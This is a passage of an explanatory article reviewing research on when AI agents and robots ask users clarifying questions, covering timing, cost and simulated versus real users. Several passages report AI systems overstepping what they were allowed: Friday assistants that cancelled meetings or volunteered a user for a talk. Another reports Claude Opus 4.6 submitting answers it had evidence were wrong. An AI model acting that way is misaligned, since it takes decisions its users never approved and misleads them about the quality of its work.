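Annoyance also affected people's answers. During a simulated rise in temperature, the robot stopped and asked what its safety limit should be. One person set the limit "really high so I won't be bothered again", which weakened the robot's protection against overheating. A coding agent that asks for permission too often could similarly push its user into approving everything.

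Every robot in the study asked questions, so the study can't show whether asking was worthwhile overall. Beginners said the questions helped them understand the robot's problems, but experts were less satisfied, mainly because they grew tired of answering.

### Office assistants with a deadline

When a robot waits for an answer, the delay may affect only its own task, but in an office it may also hold up other people. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes assistants called Friday, which a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each Friday acted for one person, and its tasks included rescheduling meetings and ordering lunch. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew best, but colleagues might be kept waiting in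 the meeting room until the user replied.

The first version learned rules from its user's past choices. Some rules said what to do, and others said when to leave a decision to the user. When Friday left a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues wasted their time in the meeting room. The researchers then gave the user five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. This helped, but it led to several serious mistakes:

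- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- One cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- One volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The time limit prevented endless waiting but took no account of how bad Friday's own decision might be. Scerri and colleagues replaced the rules with plans that set out in advance who should hold the decision, for how long, and when to buy more time. In the plan they write as H(5)A, Friday asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself. The value of a plan of this kind, with a time limit *T*, is:

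∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> P(*t*) [Q<sub>user</sub>(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t* + P(no reply by *T*) × [Q<sub>Friday</sub>(*T*) − W(*T*)]

P(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, Q is the expected quality of a decision by the user or Friday, and W is the harm the delay has done so far, which grows until a deadline and then stays constant.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and there is an even chance of a reply at the end of each five minutes. Waiting has cost 1 point after five minutes and 4 points after ten. The best plan then depends on the quality of Friday's own decision:

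| Plan | Friday's decision is worth 6 | Friday's decision is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6 | −10 |
| Ask, wait five minutes, then decide | 7 | −1 |
| Ask, wait ten minutes, then decide | 6.5 | 2.5 |

If Friday could make a reasonable decision on its own, it should wait five minutes for the user's answer. If its decision could be disastrous, such as cancelling the director's meeting, it should wait longer. It could also postpone the meeting, which inconvenienced everyone but gave the user more time to answer. Because Friday now planned several steps ahead, it could determine that one long postponement was better than fifty short ones.

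The assistants made many thousands of decisions this way. Scerri and colleagues report that these were consistently sensible, though they were judging a system they had built, in their own office. Some users still wanted firmer control, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions by Friday.

The mathematics also showed that the best plan is sometimes a simple one, either deciding at once or asking and continuing to wait. This depends on how fast people reply and how quickly delay does harm.

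### Why timing became a separate problem

Most of these older systems' decisions were independent of one another. If LookOut opened a calendar that the user didn't want, it could still handle the next email correctly. A language model agent may take a hundred actions on one task, many of which depend on the same early assumption. If it takes "the old reports" to mean last year's, it may archive them, change the pages that link to them and rewrite a summary. Correcting the mistake would then require undoing all three changes.

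Interruption research examines the effect on the person. Gulati and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey, which showed that how well people do a task depends on when they are interrupted. A good time to interrupt the user may therefore be a bad time for the agent's work. A question is most likely to suit both at the start, when the user has just typed the request and is probably still at the screen. An hour later, the user may be concentrating on something else when the agent finds that it needs an answer.

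### How much agents gain by asking

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much agents lose when a long task lacks details, and how much they regain by asking. They took tasks from three benchmarks, removed one or two details from each and ran agents on the results. This produced 285 incomplete versions, in which four kinds of information could be missing:

| Kind | What the agent does not know | Example |
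|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce | A request supplies attendance and salary files but no longer says to calculate each person's earnings |
| Constraint | Which rule or limit applies | "List top customers", without saying how to rank them |
| Input | Where to find the data | "Use the latest dataset" |
| Context | Background that the user takes for granted | "Send the report to the team", without saying which team |

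The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, though Opus was not used for the code repair tasks. When the agents could ask questions, another language model simulated the user. The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Complete instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed |
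|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using online tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The size of the fall is a poor guide to ordinary requests, because Pu and colleagues chose the mix of tasks partly by whether agents failed without the missing detail. The recovery is more informative. Being able to ask raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 14% to 70% on the tool tasks that agents had always failed in trial runs, but only from 73% to 77% on those that agents sometimes completed anyway.

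Asking more questions did not reliably improve results. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points on the tool tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and gained 22 points, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing. An agent that asks few questions may therefore be choosing them well or missing chances to ask.

Pu and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the user to Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt described a user waiting to answer, the agent asked 266 questions across 300 runs on the tool tasks. When it described a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, the number fell to 124. The average share of each task completed rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the executive. The agent therefore kept about two-thirds of the benefit while asking fewer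 than half as many questions.

LookOut's thresholds changed in the same way when the user was busy, but LookOut used a table of utilities where this experiment used a sentence in the prompt. By contrast, the models that Wang and colleagues tested barely responded to a stated penalty for mistakes. A description of someone's situation may be easier for models to use than a number, though the two experiments differed in too many ways to show this.

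Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail in an instruction with a vague phrase did more harm than deleting it. In their tests on office tasks, an agent running Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 29.6% of tasks when a detail was deleted, and on 19.2% when it was made vague. In one task, the original instruction gave the exact code for a sky-blue table header. The version with the detail deleted said only to change the header's colour, and the vague version asked for "a specific shade of blue".

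Their explanation is that agents make confident assumptions about vague phrases but may notice when information is missing. That would also fit "delete the old one", which reads like a complete instruction. But the comparison covers one model on one benchmark, and it doesn't show why agents failed more often.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

Gulati and colleagues studied timing with 84 tasks from this set. In more than 6,000 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on the tool tasks only, DeepSeek V3.2, the user supplied the missing detail in a message beginning with words such as "By the way". The agents could not ask for it, so the experiment measures the value of a user's interruption, although a good question would have obtained the same information.

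As described earlier, the value of learning the goal fell steeply in the tool tasks, but results on the other two benchmarks were quite different. The table shows success in at least one of three attempts when the goal was missing.

| When the agent learned the goal | Online tools | Code repair | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
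| 30% | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

In code repair, agents that learned the goal 70% of the way through a task still did far better than agents that never learned it. In office work, the timing made no clear difference, partly because agents seldom succeeded even with complete instructions.

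The results for online tools come from only 18 pairings of a task with a model, so the difference between 0.44 and 0.39 is one pairing. The code repair results come from only 21, and this small sample may be why they fall and rise again. Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than none, but in their own code repair tests, agents did better with late information about goals, constraints or inputs than with none.

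The tool tasks were also short, at 6 to 20 actions, so ten per cent of the way through is after the first action or, in the longest tasks, the second. The finding therefore means roughly that an agent should know the goal before it starts.

One of these tasks shows how clarification loses its value when it comes late. The user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, which meant CSV, but without clarification the models produced JSON, which is meant mainly for programs. An early message about CSV fixed this. At the halfway point, two of three models had built their work around JSON and had to discard three to five actions. At 90%, all of them had finished in the wrong format.

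Gulati and colleagues explain such cases with an upper limit on the value of a late answer:

Value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(*t*))

C(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing detail. The share is smaller when the missing detail is a data source that the agent can find for itself, so an answer about it stays useful for longer. The limit assumes that the agent can't undo its actions. That is true of a sent email but not of most code edits, which may help explain why late answers still worked in code repair.

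They also argue that these patterns depend more on the task than on the model, because different models tended to succeed and fail in the same cases. But the models agreed most on office work, where timing hardly mattered. Much of the agreement probably reflects which tasks are hard.

### When agents choose the moment themselves

In another 300 sessions on office tasks, the agents could ask questions at any point. Their prompt included a warning that the task might lack critical information and an instruction to ask for it.

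| Model | Sessions in which it asked | Average point of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. The questions about goals do look late by the standard of the tool tasks, but these sessions used office tasks, where supplying the goal early had not clearly helped. The results show when the models asked, but not how much they lost by waiting. Other differences between the two models may also explain why the one that asked less often had a better success rate.

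These models all date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the rates are out of date for current agents. Not all later models ask too few questions. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, asked plenty on the planning tasks from Tang, Fan and colleagues, though often about the wrong facts.

Logs of agents in everyday use are less artificial than benchmarks, and they record how often agents pause and how often people interrupt them. But Tang, Cao and colleagues point out a bias in this sort of evidence. When a system offers help, a rejection shows that the offer was unwelcome, but when it stays silent, nothing shows whether the user needed help. Counts of pauses and interruptions are similarly ambiguous. An agent may rarely pause because it understood its instructions or because it guessed, and its user may rarely interrupt because it is working well or because nobody is watching.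 To tell these apart, developers need to check the finished work as well as count the pauses.

### Deadlines and fallbacks for a long task

The older systems treated silence as a normal outcome and planned for it.

| System | What it asked | What it did without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut | Whether the user wanted an appointment | Gave up and left the user to open the calendar |
| Remote robot, safety question | What the temperature limit should be | Stayed where it was |
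| Friday, first version | Whether the user would attend | Kept everyone waiting |
| Friday, with a time limit | The same | Decided for itself after five minutes |
| Friday, with plans | The same | Postponed the meeting, kept waiting or decided, depending on the likely harm |

This part of the older work transfers well because it doesn't depend on a list of everything the user might want. The designer needs to know only how much harm a delay does and how bad the agent's own choice could be. Suppose an agent asks in the evening whether to delete the March report, and the user has gone home. The delay does little harm and a wrong deletion could do a lot, so the agent should keep the file and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If it needs a colour for a chart due at nine the next morning, it should pick one and tell the user.

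Friday's mistakes are a reason not to set the same time limit for every question. The limit should depend on what the agent will do if it gets no answer, and some actions should have no limit. Under Tang, Cao and colleagues' rule about permission, an agent that asks to delete a file and gets no answer still has no permission to delete it.

LookOut's thresholds need more adjustment. An unwanted calendar window was equally annoying whenever it appeared, but an agent's wrong assumption does more damage with every action that builds on it. Suppose a question is as much trouble as three of the agent's actions, and a wrong assumption would go unnoticed for *N* more actions, all of which the agent would have to redo. On average, asking saves work when the agent's confidence in its assumption is below 1 − 3/*N*. That threshold is 70% with 10 actions ahead and 95% with 60. An agent that is 90% sure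 should therefore ask before a long stretch of dependent work but not before a short one.

The calculation changes as the work goes on. After 50 of the 60 actions, a question can keep only the last ten from being wasted, and if the assumption was wrong, the agent has 50 actions to redo. The question may still be worth asking if nobody would otherwise catch the mistake before the work goes out. But the agent should now account for the rework a correction would require, which a fixed table of utilities can't do.

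This is a reason to ask early, though not always before doing anything. In the office tasks, agents wasted none of the first tenth of their work, because opening a browser or finding a page is useful whatever the user wants. By 90% of the way through, up to 22% of their work was wasted. In the tool tasks, up to 38% was already wasted at the first point measured. Gulati and colleagues count as wasted any action that did not appear in the runs with complete instructions, so some of these actions were useful exploration.

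An agent told to "clean up the old reports" can open the folder and read the files first, since reading doesn't commit it to anything. It should ask before moving or deleting any of them.

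## The person who answers, real and simulated

An agent that asks a good question at a good time still depends on the person it asks. Most older models treated that person as an oracle who is always available and always right, and they gave every question the same penalty. The oracular POMDP of 2007, for example, let a robot consult its oracle from anywhere at a constant penalty. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, object that people in a real building may be out, busy or mistaken, and that some mind questions more than others.

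### Availability, accuracy and cost

Their model replaces the oracle with three numbers for each person:

- Availability, α, is the probability that the person answers at all.
- Accuracy, η, is the probability that an answer is right, if the person gives one.
- Cost, λ, is the penalty for asking. The robot pays it only if the person answers.

If the person answers with probability α, and an answer is right with probability η, a robot that asks gets a right answer with probability αη, a wrong one with probability α(1 − η), and no answer with probability 1 − α.

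In their test problem, a robot sets off for one of two places and has a 75% chance of reaching the one it aimed for. It must then choose between two turns, and the correct one depends on which place it has reached. The robot earns 10 points for the correct turn and loses 10 for the wrong one. A person at each place can tell the robot where it is, but the robot loses 1 point for each answer.

If the robot guesses, it earns 5 points on average. If it follows an answer, it earns 20η − 10, minus one point for asking. The gain from asking is therefore α(20η − 16), assuming both people are equally available and accurate. The last column of the table adds a case not in the model, where the robot loses the point even when nobody answers.

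| The person | Guess | Ask, silence is free | Ask, silence costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, always right | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Answers 70% of the time, always right | 5 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Answers 70% of the time, right 90% | 5 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Answers 20% of the time, right 90% | 5 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Answers 70% of the time, right 80% | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |

Asking a person who is right 80% of the time doesn't help here, because the robot's own guess is right 75% of the time and the question deducts a point. If there is no penalty for an unanswered request, the robot loses nothing by trying someone who is rarely there. Rosenthal and colleagues assume that a request doesn't bother people who ignore it. That is doubtful for an agent that sends messages, since a notification can interrupt someone who never replies. If unanswered requests also carry a penalty, the robot should not ask the person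 who answers 20% of the time.

People also differ from sensors because asking the same person the same question again brings no new evidence. In the model, the robot therefore takes its best action without help if nobody answers.

Designers seldom know α and η in advance, so the robot estimates them as it works and makes a new plan only when an estimate has changed significantly. In a test with no real people, after 5,000 simulated runs, it estimated the availability of two people at 67% and 41%, close to the true values of 70% and 40%. A coding agent with one user can't ask the thousands of questions that a robot might ask in a busy building.

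### CoBot's questions to real people

Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) had already tried a robot called CoBot with real people in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*. CoBot led visitors to meetings and worked out its position from Wi-Fi signals. When it was lost, it could show the visitor a map and ask them to click on its location.

CoBot used either of two signs that it was lost: its estimate of its position was spread too widely, or its likely positions called for different next moves. The researchers compared rules for asking on an 818-metre route with twelve meetings.

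| When CoBot asked | Questions | Waiting for answers | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 s | 1,666 s |
| When it had both signs | 8 | 64 s | 1,547 s |
| When its estimate was too wide | 25 | 200 s | 1,523 s |
| When the next moves conflicted | 38 | 304 s | 1,495 s |
| When it had either sign | 62 | 496 s | 1,511 s |

Including stops to replan, CoBot finished in 1,653 seconds when it asked only if both signs were present, 1,692 seconds when it never asked, and 2,015 seconds when it asked if either sign was present. When it required both signs, it never asked in a corridor, where an answer would have had no value because every likely position called for the same move.

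The waiting time is exactly eight seconds per question in every row, so the comparison seems to use a fixed time for each answer. The best rule saved only 39 seconds, and a visitor who took 13 seconds to answer each question instead of eight would have cancelled that saving.

Five people who had never been in the building then followed CoBot to four meetings each. It asked them all nearly the same number of questions. Four of the five said that it asked too many, but four would use it again. The one who might not gave the number of questions the worst possible rating and said he would use CoBot again only if it asked fewer. Five people are too few to establish an average, but their different responses cast doubt on setting the same penalty per question for everyone.

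CoBot had no arms, so it also needed someone to press the lift buttons. *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) addresses what the robot should do when nobody is at the lift. It could wait there or go and interrupt someone in an office.

The researchers first surveyed 50 people. Most thought that the robot should look for help at the lift before trying an office, and 80% said they would be more willing to leave their office if it had already done so. Willingness also depended on how recently and how often the robot had asked them before, and on whether their last trip had been necessary. If they had walked to the lift and found nobody else there, 69% would help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if somebody else had turned up in the meantime.

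Their robot waits at the lift for about as long as it would take to fetch someone from an office, then goes to get someone. If fetching someone takes three minutes, the worst case is three minutes of waiting followed by three of fetching, twice as long as going at once. An agent waiting for its user could apply the same rule when a colleague also knows the answer.

In the building, CoBot at first waited at the lift for help. Over 66 tasks that involved changing floors, it waited one minute on average, although Rosenthal and Veloso had observed that people used the lift only every five to ten minutes. Curious people had been following the robot and helping it. By the time the researchers tried the new method, the novelty had worn off, and CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds before it went looking for someone. They compare this favourably with five to ten minutes, but the 190 seconds doesn't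 include the time spent finding a helper. The one-minute average is the more useful result because it suggests that a short trial of a new assistant will overestimate how readily people answer it.

### A wheelchair that learned how its user spoke

In work from 2007 and 2008, Finale Doshi and Nicholas Roy built a dialogue manager for a robotic wheelchair that took spoken commands. Most POMDP managers used fixed numbers for how likely a user was to choose each word and how much a question would annoy that user. The wheelchair started with rough estimates and revised them as it talked to its user, so it could learn that person's vocabulary and tolerance for questions.

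Such a system learns slowly from ordinary replies, because a bad outcome doesn't reveal which estimate was wrong. The wheelchair could therefore also ask which action it should have taken. Suppose a user says "take me down" and the wheelchair asks where they want to go. If the user later says it should have driven straight to the lift, the wheelchair learns what "down" means to this person and that the question was unnecessary, without the user having to rate their annoyance numerically.

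The method required goals, actions and words to form fairly small, discrete sets so that the system could keep an estimate for each combination. It also relied on the user's corrections being accurate. Rosenthal and colleagues criticize a related 2008 method by Doshi, Joelle Pineau and Roy for similarly depending on accurate answers from an oracle.

A question about past behaviour needs no such lists. A coding agent can ask, "Should I have checked with you before I moved those files?" and store the answer as a sentence. It is hard to know how far the answer applies. "No, that was fine" may cover moving files within a project but not deleting them. One of the Friday assistants cancelled a director's meeting because it had generalised too far from a few examples.

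### Simulated callers

A dialogue manager that learns by trial and error needs thousands of conversations, including many bad ones. Few people would sit through them, so from the late 1990s researchers trained dialogue managers on user simulators. A typical simulator picks a goal, such as a flight to Boston, and answers each question according to set probabilities, sometimes with added errors like those a speech recogniser makes. The dialogue manager receives a reward if the conversation succeeds and a small penalty for each turn.

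A policy trained this way learns what works on the simulator. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Jost Schatzmann and colleagues found that a policy trained on a poor simulator could do well when tested on that simulator but fail on a more sophisticated one. Success on the training simulator is therefore weak evidence of how the policy will do with real callers.

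A policy trained on a simulator whose only replies are "yes" and "no" never encounters the unexpected replies that caused nearly all the errors in AT&T's telephone systems. Repeated checking also looks better than it is when simulated callers never tire, because real callers may lose patience, as Varges and colleagues suspected theirs did.

Simulation can also exaggerate a real advantage. Roy and colleagues tested their POMDP manager with simulated users who behaved exactly as its model predicted. Its lead over the manager it was compared with was much smaller with two of the three real users.

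### Training language models to ask

Language models can play a much more varied user than the old simulators could, and developers now use them to train other models. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, built an early version called action-based contrastive self-training. It starts with conversations in which the right move at each turn, to clarify or to answer, is already known, and it works as follows:

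1. For each turn, a language model writes a reply that makes the wrong move, to set against the right one.
2. During training, the model under training writes its own reply. If this makes the wrong move, it becomes the losing example.
3. If it makes the right move, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the winning example if that answer is good enough and the losing one if it isn't.
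4. Training makes the winning example more likely and the losing one less likely.

The third step matters because a question can be appropriate and still lead to a bad answer. On questions about financial tables, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with this method on 50 examples chose correctly between clarifying and answering 91.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% after ordinary training. The method's advantage shrank with 250 examples, to 94.8% against 93.1%. The models are long out of date, and the method needs someone to label in advance when a question is appropriate.

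Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, add the question of whether the user can answer. They worked with bug reports that lacked details. "Share the stack trace" asks for an error listing that the user can copy, while "What is the middleware execution order?" asks about the inside of a program that the user may never have seen. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to write all its questions before a separate coding agent begins work. Its reward has four equal parts:

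- The bug report doesn't already contain the answer.
- The question is specific to this report and doesn't repeat another.
- The user can answer it, which in practice means that the complete report contains the answer.
- It concerns a kind of information that tends to help the agent, above all what went wrong.

GPT-5 played the user, with the complete report in front of it. The table shows the results on 250 reports.

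| Who wrote the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Share the user could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5 but asked about 40% fewer questions. It may have asked fewer partly because 26% of its questions were about the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

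When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left the third part out of the reward, success fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. Their figures make this uncertain. The user could answer 34% of that version's questions, the same share as for GPT-5 nano, which reached 29.6% success, so something besides answerability must have changed as well.

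### What happened when people replaced the simulator

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on simulated users and then tested it with real people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but revealed only what it asked for. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description.

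When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised this share from 28% to 78%. When it could not ask questions, the share was 15% before training and 14% after, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

The researchers also trained a version on impatient users, who stopped answering after a random number of questions. They expected it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. It recovered 66% of the details from impatient test users, while the version trained on patient users recovered 69%.

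Seventy-six people then completed 456 rounds with either the original assistant or the one trained on patient users. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Original assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 s | 440 s |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
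| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gain in similarity nearly doubled, but both gains are small on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People answered fewer questions but read and wrote more, so they saved less effort than one would expect from the number of questions alone. The study measured similarity by computer, which doesn't show whether people were more satisfied.

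The simulator set its users' patience at random, regardless of the quality of the questions, but real people stopped answering sooner with the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. If so, the number of questions a person will answer depends on what they have already been asked.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, designed a score that counts both needless questions and missed ones. A benchmark can favour agents that guess luckily if it rewards only finished work, or agents that ask about everything if it rewards only detecting gaps. They put three to five "blockers" in each of 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks. These are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that the agent can't look up or reasonably guess. For example, one database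 task is to count "quick pit stops", but it doesn't give a time limit for "quick".

An agent discovers most blockers only as it works. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. An agent that must ask all its questions before it starts would miss most blockers.

The score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that concern a real blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent asks about:

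Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The table gives results for models from early 2026. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks solved, all details given / agent must ask | Ask-F1 | Coding tasks solved, all details given / agent must ask | Ask-F1 |
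|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% / 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% / 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% / 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% / 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% / 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% / 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% / 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% / 9.4% | 29.9% |

The models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one blocker in seven, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about most of them but wasted nearly two-thirds of its questions. Noticing a problem didn't always lead to a question. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 database failures in which Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong aim or handed in work it had reason to distrust. In eight, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it instead of asking.

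Much of the steep fall in tasks solved comes from the rule that an agent must resolve every blocker. If Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it would find all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on 36% of tasks, close to its actual 39.3%. The same calculation gives a figure far too low for GPT-5.4, so the chances can't be independent for every model. Still, an agent with a low success rate here may have found most of the blockers.

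Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 had a score of 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 77.33, compared with 38.33 for Opus 4.6 and 9.67 for GPT-5.4. The scores are probably percentages of tasks solved. They are best compared with one another, not with the paper's results, because the paper's overall figure for Opus 4.6 was only 24%. It is no longer safe to assume that leading models can't tell when to ask, at least when they are told in a prompt that a knowledgeable person is available.

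Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask questions. It earned 0.3 for each question about a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a bonus for the share of blockers it found. Leaving the bonus aside, a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being about a blocker. Training improved precision, recall and task success. Training on database tasks also improved questions about code, and training on code improved questions about databases, so the model had learned more than the habits of one field. But the rewards and penalties for asking are the same for every user, whatever the stakes.

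The "human" in the benchmark is a language model that compares each question with a list of blockers. If the question matches one, the agent gets the prepared answer. Otherwise it gets the words "irrelevant question". This makes the scores repeatable, but most colleagues would be less strict. A broad question gets no information, and a question that covers two blockers resolves only one. Like older oracles, the simulated human also always replies and always has the exact value.

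### Where people took part

Much of the evidence on asking comes from simulations, and the kind of answerer limits what each study can show.

| Who or what answered | Studies |
|---|---|
| People using a robot or telephone system | Roy and colleagues (3 people), Rosenthal and colleagues (5), Fong and colleagues (8), Whitney and colleagues (16), Varges and colleagues (40), Bohus and Rudnicky (46) |
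| People using a language model | Pranav M R and colleagues (76) |
| A language model playing the user | Pu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, and the training and first tests by Pranav M R and colleagues |
| A language model choosing from prepared answers | Trinh and colleagues |
| A program following set probabilities | Rosenthal and colleagues |

The studies with people are mostly small and old. The studies with simulated users cover hundreds of tasks and are good evidence that one agent finds more missing facts than another. They are weak evidence about how much questions annoy people, because a language model doesn't get tired of them, and about the mistakes people make when answering, because the simulated user's instructions usually contain the right answer.

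### Users who don't know, change their minds or approve everything

Users often don't know the answer, even in the bug reports. The complete reports answered only about 37% of the questions from GPT-5 and CLARITI. Real users might know more than they wrote down, or less. An agent should treat "I don't know" differently from silence, because the person has spent time on the question and the reply shows that asking them again is pointless. The agent can then ask for something the user can observe or do, such as running a command and copying the result.

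Some users don't know the answer to an agent's question because they haven't decided, so their reply can't be judged for accuracy. A user who has never thought about how long to keep old reports may make up a number if the agent demands one. The agent would do better to explain what depends on the choice, or to pick a setting that is easy to change and tell the user it has done so.

The 2011 model assumes that asking a question never changes the state. This is true when the robot asks where it is, but a question about a user's wishes can change them. A user who wanted the old reports gone may want to keep them when the agent asks whether the auditors have finished. The POMDP can represent this by allowing the state to change after a question. Neither test by Pranav M R and colleagues shows how the trained assistant would handle a change of mind, because the simulated users had a fixed description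 to match and the real participants could look at the photograph throughout. When a user does change their mind, an agent should treat the later answer as the current instruction, then check which finished work depended on the earlier one.

The user who approves almost everything is the hardest to detect, because they are available, answer quickly and seem accurate. Suppose an agent is 75% sure that the user wants the March report deleted, and asks. This user says yes to every right proposal and to four in five wrong ones. After a "yes", the probability that the proposal is right is 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79%, only four percentage points higher than before the agent asked.

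A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the user approves bad proposals. The user's answers are right 80% of the time because most of the agent's proposals are right. If the agent assumes that "yes" and "no" are each 80% reliable, it will calculate a 92% probability that the proposal is right after a "yes". It needs to know both how often the user accepts good proposals and how often they accept bad ones. It can estimate the second from past approvals that the user later reversed, though there will be few of these if the user never checks the results.

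An agent can also ask a question that can't be answered with "yes", such as "Should I delete the March report or move it to the archive?" A careless user may still pick an option without thinking. If that user chooses deletion and the report has no backup, the agent should make one before deleting it, because the user's approval is hardly any evidence that deletion is the right choice, even though it gives the agent permission.
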